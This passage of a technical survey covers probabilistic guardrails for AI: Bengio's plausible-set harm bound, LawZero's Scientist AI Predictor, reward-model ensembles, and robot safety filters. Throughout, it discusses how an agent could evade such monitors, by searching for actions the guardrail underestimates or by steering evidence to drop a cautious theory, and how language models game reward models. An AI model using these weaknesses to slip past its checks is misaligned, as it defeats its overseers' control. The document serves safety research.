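To test these guardrails, Bengio and colleagues used a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and has to learn how much reward each one gives. Each of the ten arms has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no weights determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and the agent receives that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each episode uses newly drawn features and weights.

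Ten hidden weights give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, each with a prior of 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. The agent updates its posterior after every pull and picks arms at random, with higher probability for those with higher expected rewards.

The bandit explodes, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeds a limit. The researchers set this limit to the expected mean reward of the best arm, about 4.1, so in a typical episode pulling that arm causes an explosion about half the time. This imitates a situation where profit and safety conflict. An episode also ends after 25 pulls or when the guardrail refuses all ten arms.

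They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several values of C:

| Guardrail | Harm probability it compares with C | Deaths and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | That of the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average | The posterior average | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C, generally less reward than with cheating |
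| Largest product | That of the theory with the largest posterior times harm | About as conservative as the plausible set with a small α |
| Plausible set | The highest in the set | α near 0: almost everything refused, few deaths, little reward. α near 1: few refusals, frequent deaths, and more reward up to a point |

At C = 0.1 and high α, the extra reward starts to shrink again because the agent dies too early to collect it. The largest-product guardrail was cautious, even though its theorem doesn't apply here because the agent's choices affect the data and different weights can represent the same theory.

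The theorem for the plausible set applies only if α is very small. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If α is above 0.00098, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Such a small α stops almost everything because all 1,024 theories are in the plausible set before the first pull, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. Under that theory, an arm with five features has an average reward of 5 and explodes about 80 per cent of the time. At C = 0.1, only arms with at most two features pass, and only about one arm in eighteen has so few. The guardrail therefore refuses all ten arms before the first pull in more than half of all episodes. A guardrail that uses the posterior average also allows arms with three or four features, and refuses all ten less than 1 per cent of the time.

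A large α, by contrast, leaves the guardrail with very few theories. When all the posteriors are equal, the cut-off keeps the first 1/α theories in the ranking, and their order is arbitrary. With α = 0.1, the guardrail starts with ten of the 1,024 theories, so whether it predicts an explosion depends on how the theories happen to be numbered.

With intermediate values of α, the plausible set did about as well as the average, sometimes with lower rewards and more deaths and sometimes with higher rewards and fewer deaths. The experiment therefore shows that the bound behaves as the theory predicts, but gives no clear reason to prefer the worst case over the average at settings where the agent can still act.

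The researchers also measured how tight the bound is, using an agent that pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes without refusals or deaths. For larger α, the highest harm probability in the set exceeded the true one much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this good overall rate came from the less dangerous actions. For actions whose true harm probability was 0.5, the kind a guardrail is meant to stop, a large α usually produced an estimate that was too low.

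### The true theory, a countable list and an exact posterior

In the bandit, the true weights are always among the 1,024 possibilities. Outside problems like this, realizability (the true theory being on the list) is the hardest condition to meet. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is not on the list and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to it. But these theories are closest in their predictions of observations, and they can be far off about harm.

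The critique *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* goes further and calls the guarantee circular, because checking that the list contains a theory that is right about harm requires already knowing what the guarantee is supposed to establish. LessWrong automatically rejected the piece under its ban on AI-written work, so it carries no authority beyond its argument. The point is fair for a system that works in an open-ended environment, where nobody can do such a check. But calling the guardrail worthless without realizability is an overstatement. Any plausible theory that overestimates the harm of an action still gets the action blocked, although there is no longer a proof that the list contains such a theory.

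Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid needing a complete true theory. People facing a dangerous decision come up with cautious explanations of what could go wrong without a theory of everything. Finding bounds that work with such partial explanations remains an open problem.

The list must also be countable. The proof for independent data first shows that the posterior converges for almost every theory drawn from the prior, which covers each individual theory only if each has a positive prior. If each theory gives an exact rate of complaints, and the rate can be any number between 0 and 1, each theory has a prior of 0 and the floor is 0 too. For smooth families of theories with a fixed number of parameters, older results show that the posterior still converges on the truth. Designers could also round the rate to a grid, but the true rate probably isn't on the grid, so realizability would fail.

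The third condition is an exact posterior. Bengio describes the experiments in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* as toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be exact. For anything larger, the 2024 paper proposes training a neural network to estimate posteriors, so that most of the computation happens once, in training, and each later estimate is quick. Finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. A theory with a posterior of 0.00005 turns up about once in 20,000 random draws, and it takes around 60,000 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The researchers suggest that another trained network could search for cautious theories.

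Estimating the harm probabilities with a network also weakens the guarantee "for all actions", because the theorem covers every action only if those probabilities are exact. An agent can look for actions whose harm the network underestimates, and the paper leaves open how to correct for this. It also leaves open how to turn a prohibition written in ordinary language into a variable with a probability, though it suggests keeping several formal interpretations of the rule and a probability for each.

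### The Scientist AI Predictor

Bengio has since pursued the idea of a learned estimate at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). LawZero's design, called Scientist AI, centres on the *Predictor*, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For example, it might return 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", an illustration from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*.

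The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a safety argument for the Predictor. It doesn't cite the 2024 bound, and it addresses a different danger, that a powerful predictor could develop its own goals and give false answers to achieve them. A guardrail with hidden goals would be worse than none, because people would trust its estimates.

Two features of the training are supposed to prevent this. The first is how the data are labeled. The designers label a sentence as fact only if it records a measurement, a proof or the output of a program. They label everything else as a *communication act*, such as "someone wrote that the product is safe". The Predictor then has to explain why someone wrote the sentence, and it treats the product's safety as a hidden variable with a probability. The aim is for the network to learn about people's goals and deceptions without imitating them.

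The other feature is *consequence invariance*, which means the training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the problem this prevents with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to be right. Training on a fixed set of past data does not reward such behavior.

Bengio and colleagues state this precisely as a symmetry condition. If two futures are equally probable under the prior and differ only in how chance events turn out, swapping them must not change the training. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, influenced by the published predictions. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the marker from both sides to a point 5 steps to the right, because it would have to pull equally towards the point 5 steps to the left. It could still hold the marker at the centre, which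 is its own mirror image. They present this as a limitation of the example. The symmetry therefore protects only against goals that have a different, equally probable mirror image.

### A veto on the rise in the odds

The Scientist AI guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm twice, once assuming that the system releases its answer and once assuming that it withholds it. The guardrail converts each estimate to *odds*, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and compares the logarithms of the two odds. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a chosen threshold, the system outputs "noprediction" instead.

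LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that answering would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, answering would raise the odds of harm from 0.0101 to 0.43, a rise of 3.75 in log-odds. If the chance without the answer were already 29 per cent, the rise would be only 0.05 in log-odds, and with a trigger of 0.1 the system would release the answer. The 2024 rule with C = 0.05 would block the answer in both cases.

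A measure of this kind suits a prohibition on causing an outcome, because it counts only what the answer adds. Using it also means assuming that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

The guardrail uses the Predictor's single averaged estimate, with no maximum over theories. A component called the Explainer improves the estimate by proposing hidden facts that might matter and averaging over them. How far averaging departs from the worst-case rule depends on how common the harm is anyway.

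Suppose a harm has a probability of one in a million whatever the system does, except under one theory with a posterior of 0.001, which gives it a probability of 0.7 if the system answers. Answering raises the average probability to about 0.0007. A guardrail with C = 0.05 would not block the answer, but the log-odds rise by about 6.5. With a trigger of 0.1 on that rise, the theory could cause the answer to be blocked even if its posterior were only one in six million. For very rare harms, the averaging guardrail is nearly as cautious as the worst-case rule with a very small α.

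If the harm has a 2 per cent probability anyway, the same theory raises the average from 0.02 to about 0.0207 and the log-odds by 0.03, so the system answers. The worst-case rule would refuse with any α up to 0.001. When the harm is common, such as a customer ending up with a false belief, the minority theory changes the average too little for the averaging guardrail to refuse.

Two technical details also limit the caution about rare harms. To keep the log-odds finite, Bengio and colleagues replace every probability below a small fixed number with that number. If that number were 0.001, the guardrail would treat a rise from one in a million to 0.0007 as no change. The Predictor must also be accurate on very small probabilities. Their assumption about its accuracy concerns the absolute difference between its estimate and the posterior. When the posterior is one in a million, an error of 0.0005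 is small in absolute terms but very large in log-odds.

### Caution about the posterior

The 2026 paper does have a result about what it calls *epistemic caution*. At a level of 0.02, for example, the Predictor fails to be cautious if it gives an event a probability below 0.01 when the posterior is above 0.02, or above 0.99 when the posterior is below 0.98. Bengio and colleagues prove that enough training makes such failures arbitrarily rare among the questions that come up in use. The result follows quickly from the assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior on those questions.

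This guards against departures from the posterior, whereas the worst-case rule guards against errors in the posterior itself. In the shop, the average harm probability is 0.047. A Predictor that reports 0.047 has no epistemic failure, even if M3 is true and the real probability is 0.70. The paper states explicitly that its safety is relative to the posterior, not the truth, and that whether the data reveal the relevant dangers is a separate question.

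The result also covers only typical questions. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be confidently wrong on a few questions, and an agent that wants to get past the guardrail will look for those. The 2026 result allows an approximate posterior, which the 2024 bound does not, but it loses that bound's guarantee for every action.

Bengio and colleagues add safety margins to allow for errors in the estimates. If the Predictor may be off by 0.01 and the limit is 0.05, the guardrail should veto at 0.04. That would block the shop's message, but only because 0.047 happens to fall within the margin. The size of the margin is based on the network's errors and doesn't depend on how much harm a minority theory predicts.

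Dangerous readings of a rule, which they expect to push the guardrail towards withholding, also enter through the average, where the posterior weights them.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor

The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability of having a dangerous Predictor at any given point in training. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, compared with never answering, raises the log-odds of a harmful event over the whole period of use by more than a set limit. The bound is the product of two numbers.

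Bengio and colleagues define the two numbers by sorting all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. The first number is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a band. If the first is one in a billion and the second is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

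The product follows from these definitions in a few lines, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Neither can be computed directly. The researchers argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns for each. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

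They call the figure illustrative, and it depends entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. A network that has learned one wrong thing, for example that users who joke about despair are never at risk, can make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one Predictor in a hundred had learned this, the share would be 0.01. They acknowledge the problem in an appendix, describing it as harmful deviations that line up with directions in which the loss hardly changes.

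The argument has another gap, because the guardrail examines each release separately and many small rises in the posterior probability of harm can add up. If a hundred answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.09, just under a trigger of 0.1, and the rises simply added, the harm's probability would go from one in a million to nearly 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that even a perfect Predictor stays within the overall limit. One remedy they suggest is a fixed risk budget shared out over the releases.

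### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the release announcing the paper, says that the argument rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. The release also says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is true for the danger the paper addresses, since a Predictor that matches the posterior has no room for deception, but not for the committee's problem, where an accurate average can still override the member that is right.

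*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer among several, a model design that needs further checks on the whole system around it. LawZero's plans are compatible with this. According to The Logic's *the small team in montreal trying to save the world from ai*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models, and it hopes to work with companies such as Cohere. In November 2026, Be Giant wrote that researchers were still building the system.

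The 2026 paper contains no experiments and describes important parts of the system only as requirements. For example, it lists what the labelling of facts and communication acts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. The paper suggests that fine-tuning one on the labelled data could still provide early evidence.

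They also propose a test of their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many within a narrow range of loss would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, because a search can miss a rare Predictor just as a random sample can miss a rare theory.

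## Ensembles of learned models as a practical substitute

Nobody can calculate an exact posterior over a realistic range of theories, so practitioners train an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks for the same task, and use the most pessimistic output. In a guardrail, that is the highest predicted probability of harm. Most experiments, however, concern *reward models*, networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers how to score new ones. For these, the most pessimistic output is the lowest score.

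In *over-optimisation*, a language model trained on a reward model's scores learns to write answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. An ensemble of reward models helps if they don't overrate the same answers.

### Building and combining the members

The way to make members differ that takes the least computation is to change the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Designers can also vary the training data. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a robot's world model has five prediction heads, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded data. Repeating the pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text, takes the most computation.

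Suppose five reward models give an answer the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.8 and the worst member's score is 0. A common compromise subtracts a penalty for spread:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

The variance here is 0.16. With a penalty weight λ of 0.5 the answer scores 0.72, and with λ = 5 it scores 0, the same as the worst member. With λ = 10 it scores −0.8, which is lower than any member's score.

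Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all these rules from one formula. For K members with scores r, and a positive number t, the pessimistic score is

$$-t \, \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/t}\right)$$

The formula approaches the average as t grows and the worst member's score as t shrinks to 0. When t is large, it is close to the penalised average with λ = 1/(2t). In the example, t = 1 gives 0.70, against 0.72 for the penalised average. At t = 0.1 the formula gives 0.16, while the penalised average is 0. The formula never drops below the worst member's score, but the penalised average can when λ is very large, which adds caution that no member's prediction supports. The variance is also a rough estimate in a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues put its typical error at about 71 per cent for an ensemble of five.

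### Two experiments from 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles against over-optimisation in language models. In place of human judges, a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of these choices to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the choices, starting from the same pretrained network and varying only the random seed.

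One test was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With worst-member scoring or a spread penalty, the quality of the chosen answer did not decline even at n = 12,500. Plain averaging also prevented a decline when the labels were clean, but it led to over-optimisation when a quarter of them were wrong. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

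In reinforcement learning, a harder test, worst-member scoring reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

This experiment used the large reward model to measure quality, so it could not detect any mistakes that model shared with the small ones. The added label errors were also random, and people's mistakes are probably more systematic.

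In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and varied the pretraining too. They pretrained five language models with different seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

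Reward models trained on comparisons learn only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. One ensemble member might therefore add 10 to all its scores for a prompt, which would make the minimum across members meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected this by training each model so that its scores for the two answers in a pair add up to roughly zero.

In a summarisation test with the largest reward models, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's in 85.3 per cent of cases. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90 per cent for one whose members differed in pretraining. Averaging the members' scores usually performed best or close to it, and the researchers found the worst-member rule inferior overall.

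Every member of the ensemble rewarded some of the same errors, so the ensemble did too. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were in list format, compared with about 8 per cent in the human data. Summaries doubled in length after training for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers after training for factual accuracy.

### Five members with the same mistake

Suppose the online shop trains five networks on past complaints to predict whether a message will mislead a customer. Customers who rush to buy because of an "only two left" message seldom find out that more stock arrived the next day, so they don't complain. The five networks predict harm probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03, but if M3 is the true model, the real probability is 0.70.

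The worst member's estimate is 0.04, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 lets the message through. A spread penalty hardly helps, because the standard deviation is only about 0.0075 and the guardrail would have to add almost three standard deviations to the average of 0.028 to reach the threshold. If the shop trained fifty networks whose estimates varied as much, the highest would typically be about 0.045, still under the threshold, because the networks share the same mistake and their estimates differ only by a little noise.

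Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no one can detect this kind of error from the members' scores alone. The five estimates would be the same whether the true probability were 0.03 and the members were about right, or 0.70 and all of them were about 0.67 too low. To distinguish these cases, the shop needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as interviews with a sample of customers.

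Partly shared errors also limit what extra members can do. If each member's error has the same variance, and any two errors have correlation ρ, averaging J members multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho$$

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6 of its original value, and no number of members can reduce it below 0.5.

Correlations of that size occur in practice, even among models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the errors of language models judging which answer is better. Ten judges based on five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong, another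 is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent if the judges were independent. On a data set of safety preferences, the correlation was 0.60 and the three judges' majority vote was right only 68 per cent of the time.

Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by combining strong and weak judges. On the safety data, a mixed group of eleven judges provided about as much evidence as three independent ones, and its majority vote scored highest, at 71 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Replacing weak members with strong ones can therefore make an ensemble's agreement less informative.

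### Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble could still be useful if its members disagreed whenever an input was unlike their training data. Image classifiers often disagree on such inputs. In tests reported in *probly* (2026), an ensemble of image classifiers was clearly better than a single network at separating familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that process connected data, such as readings from traffic sensors along roads. Separately trained members converged to nearly the same function and still made similar predictions when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. Under that shift, the ensemble's probabilistic predictions scored less than 3 per cent better than a single model's. *Position* (2025) gives a small synthetic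 example in which a systematic bias hides uncertainty, because all the members share the bias and the resulting error is counted as noise in the data.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest an explanation for their ensembles' failures. Ensembles tend to be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad answers, but training a language model against them pushes its answers far from that boundary, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong way. An agent that searches for actions its guardrail will allow could likewise end up with actions that every model in the guardrail misjudges.

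### Reward hacking and cost since 2025

Later experiments suggest that worst-member scoring is useful, but that other methods can work as well or better. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the training cycle four times, collecting new preferences and training a new reward model in each round. Averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using the newest one alone. With larger reward models, of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, both averaging and worst-member scoring improved substantially. By the fourth round they came close to the best method, training one reward model on all the preferences collected so far. Some over-optimisation remained with every method tested.

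Afrin and Shihab compared the combination rules on 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each, and at least one was correct for about 44 of the problems. Averaging the scores of five reward models picked a correct answer for 12 problems. The worst-member rule and the spread penalty each did so for 13, which is too small a difference to justify preferring either to averaging. Using five reward models instead of one reduced how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality.

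Pessimism is also possible without an ensemble. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train one small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so they subtract the error from the answer's score. When a language model wrote up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 per cent and ended at 81.1 per cent, so caution improved quality here. Increasing the penalty's weight helped only up to a point, as accuracy at 512 answers was 81.0 per cent with a weight of 0.8 but 79.8 per cent when the penalty alone decided.

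An ensemble of K separate networks requires storing K networks and running all of them for each prediction, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes for engineering simulations. Coste and colleagues found little gain beyond four or five members. Members can share most of their network, which reduces both storage and computation. In *POETS* (2026), an ensemble of language-model policies with a shared trunk added only 7.7 per cent to the computation, and members beyond the eighth brought almost no improvement. But mistakes in a shared trunk affect every member, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were weaker when their members had the same pretraining.

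### Disagreement as a safety limit for a robot

A designer can also treat disagreement among the models as a hazard. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, did this for a robot that plans with a learned world model. The model turns camera images into a compact internal state and predicts how each action changes it. Its predictions can be very wrong where it has no training data. In a simulated driving task, the training data had no examples of a car entering a forbidden area, and when the model simulated a car doing so, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

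The researchers trained an ensemble to predict the next internal state and measured how much the members disagreed, excluding the randomness that each member predicts. The filter counts a step as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a threshold, even if no member predicts an accident. It then works out which states would lead to a failure whatever the robot did, and overrides any action that leads toward such a state.

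The researchers set the threshold using recorded data held back from training, so that the filter would rarely flag familiar situations. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about how many hazards the filter misses. In a version of the driving task where the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states, but only 43 per cent after the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3.

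They also tested the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each filter ran from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and members' disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
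| Known failures and raw spread of predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and largest noise any member expects | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

The disagreement filter halved the failures and raised the success rate, but it required many more interventions. Raw spread prevented slightly more failures but left the task unfinished more than a quarter of the time. The last measure, the largest noise level that any member predicts, is common in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns only from recorded data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it because it takes little compute and is easy to implement.

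A 20 per cent failure rate is much better than 41 per cent, but it is still much too high for a prohibition. Seo and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for the whole system, and they point out that the world model can be wrong even in situations that the ensemble classifies as familiar.

### What separates an ensemble from a plausible set

Taking the highest harm estimate from an ensemble is similar to taking the highest estimate from a set of plausible theories. In both cases, the result is high enough if at least one member doesn't underestimate the harm. The bound from Bengio and colleagues gives a reason to expect such a member in a plausible set, because it assumes that the true theory is among those considered. An ensemble contains only the models that training produced, and none of them has to be correct or even cautious.

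Training also tends to leave out the theories that the worst-case rule needs. In the shop, only M3, which has a posterior of 0.05, predicts serious harm. Even if each network's theory were drawn at random from the posterior, an ensemble of five would include M3 only 23 per cent of the time, and raising this to 95 per cent would take 59 networks. Real training looks for a good fit to the data, so it probably finds theories like M3 even less often.

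The spread among members isn't a substitute for the posterior either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows this in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Where the data leave several solutions open, the members disagree because they start from different random weights. If the standard deviation of those weights is twice the prior's, the variance among members is four times the exact posterior variance, and if it is half the prior's, the variance is a quarter. A designer can therefore make an ensemble look more or less certain by changing the spread of the starting weights, without any change in the evidence.

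The ensemble's members have no posterior weights, so designers can't apply the cut-offs α and β to them. Suppose one of the five networks trained badly and predicts a harm probability of 0.70 for every message, including "Your parcel has arrived". If it were a theory in a plausible set, each harmless delivery notice that the shop checked would lower its weight, until the weight fell below the cut-off. In an ensemble, the network blocks every message until someone notices and retrains or removes it.

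## What the worst-case rule protects when the ontology changes

Evidence can remove a model that overstates harm from the plausible set, but it can also remove one that is right about harm, and the worst-case rule then loses the caution that model provided. This matters most when an agent changes its ontology, because the model with the best forecasts may not represent the thing the prohibition is about.

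Designers can write a prohibition that still applies when the ontology changes in two ways. They can define the forbidden event on the record of actions and observations, which all the models share, or they can calculate the probability of harm under each model, in that model's own terms, and use the highest.

### Events defined on the record

Because Cohen and Hutter's events are sets of histories, a program can check them without using a world model. Telling a customer that two items are left while the stock record shows fifty is the same event whether the agent models customers as having beliefs or as sources of clicks. Their safety proof also holds whatever the true model contains. For events like this, and with β high enough, the prohibition is independent of the agent's ontology.

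"Do not give the user a false belief" is a different kind of rule, because two customers can leave identical records and believe different things. A designer could define the prohibited event with a fixed model, for example "the assistant sends a message to which M3 gives a harm probability above 0.5". A program can check that, and the definition stays the same after the agent has abandoned M3. But it also stays the same if M3 was wrong, so the agent can never use what it learns about customers to apply the rule better.

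The record also has a vocabulary, the list of possible actions and observations. De Blanc keeps this list fixed when he compares ontologies, and leaves open what to do if someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors. If the shop lets its assistant telephone customers, an event defined by the text of messages doesn't cover the calls.

### Adding a permissive model

With a harm variable, the guardrail uses the highest probability of H = 1 in the plausible set S. Adding a model m to the set can never lower that number:

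$$\max_{i \in S \cup \{m\}} P(H=1 \mid i) \;\ge\; \max_{i \in S} P(H=1 \mid i)$$

For the message "Only two left at this price", the maximum over M1 and M3 is 0.70. Adding M2, or a thousand more models like it, doesn't change that maximum. An agent under pressure to sell therefore can't lower it by thinking up innocent explanations, and would have to remove M3 instead.

Adding a model to the *list* is slightly less harmless, because its share of the posterior has to come from the others. Suppose the agent proposes a new permissive model halfway through and gives it a tenth of the posterior. M3's share falls from 0.05 to 0.045, so at α = 0.05 it drops out. The argument therefore requires a fixed prior that gives some weight from the start to every model the agent will ever consider. Cohen and Hutter's class of programs meets this condition automatically, but a short list that engineers extend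 now and then does not.

With a fixed prior and Bayes' rule, only evidence can remove M3. But the agent partly chooses its own evidence, and it might gather evidence against M3 by seeking out customers who read everything literally. Cohen and Hutter prove the lower bound on the true model's posterior for every policy, including one that picks each action to reduce that posterior. The bound holds because the next observation comes from the true model whatever the agent does. If M3 is true and has a prior of 0.24, then with probability at least 0.95 its posterior stays at or above 0.012 for the whole run, and any α below 0.012 keeps it in the set.

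This holds only if the agent can't edit the prior, the stored data or the program that does the updating. It also protects a strict model only if that model is true. If M3 is false, the evidence may well remove it, which is how the guardrail is supposed to learn that most customers take the message literally.

### When the permissive model predicts better

So far M1 and M2 have predicted the same observations. Suppose the shop starts to record returned goods. M2 correctly predicts a return rate of 2 per cent, while M1 and M3 predict 3 per cent. After about 2,300 customers, the posterior will typically be 0.98 for M2, about 0.018 for M1 and 0.0015 for M3.

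At β = 0.95 the plausible set now contains only M2, because 0.98 already exceeds the cut-off, and the result is the same at α = 0.05. The highest harm probability in the set is 0, so the guardrail allows "Only two left" and would also allow an outright lie. The prohibition no longer blocks either message, although nobody changed the rule and the data that caused this were about returns.

This is consistent with the mathematics, which gives M3's posterior less than a 1 per cent chance of ever falling so low if M3 is the true model. M3 is not true, because it is wrong about returns, but it may still be the only model on the list that is right about what customers believe. The floor doesn't protect a model that is right about harm but slightly wrong about something else, as any real model would be.

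A lower α would delay the loss. At α = 0.001, M3 is still in the set, but it drops out after a few hundred more customers if the return rates stay as they are.

A more durable remedy is to pair the good forecaster with a strict twin, a model that makes the same predictions about everything the shop can observe but gives the message a higher probability of harm. Suppose the shop had split M2's prior of 0.28 from the start, leaving 0.27 for M2 and giving 0.01 to a twin that puts the probability of harm at 0.70. No data can change the 27 to 1 ratio between them. As the pair takes over the posterior, the twin's share approaches 1/28, or about 0.036, so with a β of 0.97 or an α of 0.03 the twin eventually stays in the set permanently. Cohen and Hutter's proof works the same way, since μ_E, the model in which rewards stop after the event, is a strict twin of the true one. Each good forecaster needs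 its own twin, because a better forecaster without one would end the prohibition.

### A model without the forbidden concept

M2 has no concept of belief, so its harm probability of 0 was only a convention. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar case, an AI that makes long-term forecasts from principles about memes and sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs. Instead of scoring the missing concept as 0, the guardrail could treat it as certain harm and score it as 1, or it could record that the model has no answer and leave it out of the maximum. The table compares the three choices, first while α = 0.05 keeps all three models in the set and then after M2 has taken over.

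| Score for M2 | "Only two left" (M1, M2, M3 plausible) | "Your parcel has arrived" (M1, M2, M3 plausible) | An outright lie (only M2 plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Block | Send | Send |
| 1 | Block | Block | Block |
| No answer | Block | Send | Ask a person |

A score of 1 blocks everything for as long as M2 is plausible. Because M2 is the best forecaster, the block would be permanent, and the same would happen with any model written purely in terms of physics. Recording no answer seems the most sensible choice. As long as other models can score the message, this has the same effect as a score of 0. Once none of them is left, the guardrail has no scores to take a maximum over and has to ask someone.

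The guardrail could also go further and apply the cut-offs only to the models that have the concept. After M2's rise, the ratio of M1 to M3 is still 12 to 1, so their shares are about 0.92 and 0.08 when only those two are counted. M3 passes both α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, and "Only two left" stays blocked however good M2's forecasts become. But then a better theory can never correct a mistaken concept. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Under a rule against releasing phlogiston, only models that contain phlogiston would count, so modern chemistry would be excluded.

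It is also hard to tell when a model has no answer. A trained network returns a number for any question, even if nothing inside it corresponds to a belief. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption it may be difficult even to define an honest answer, because the question may be about something that isn't in the AI's model.

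### Translating a prohibition

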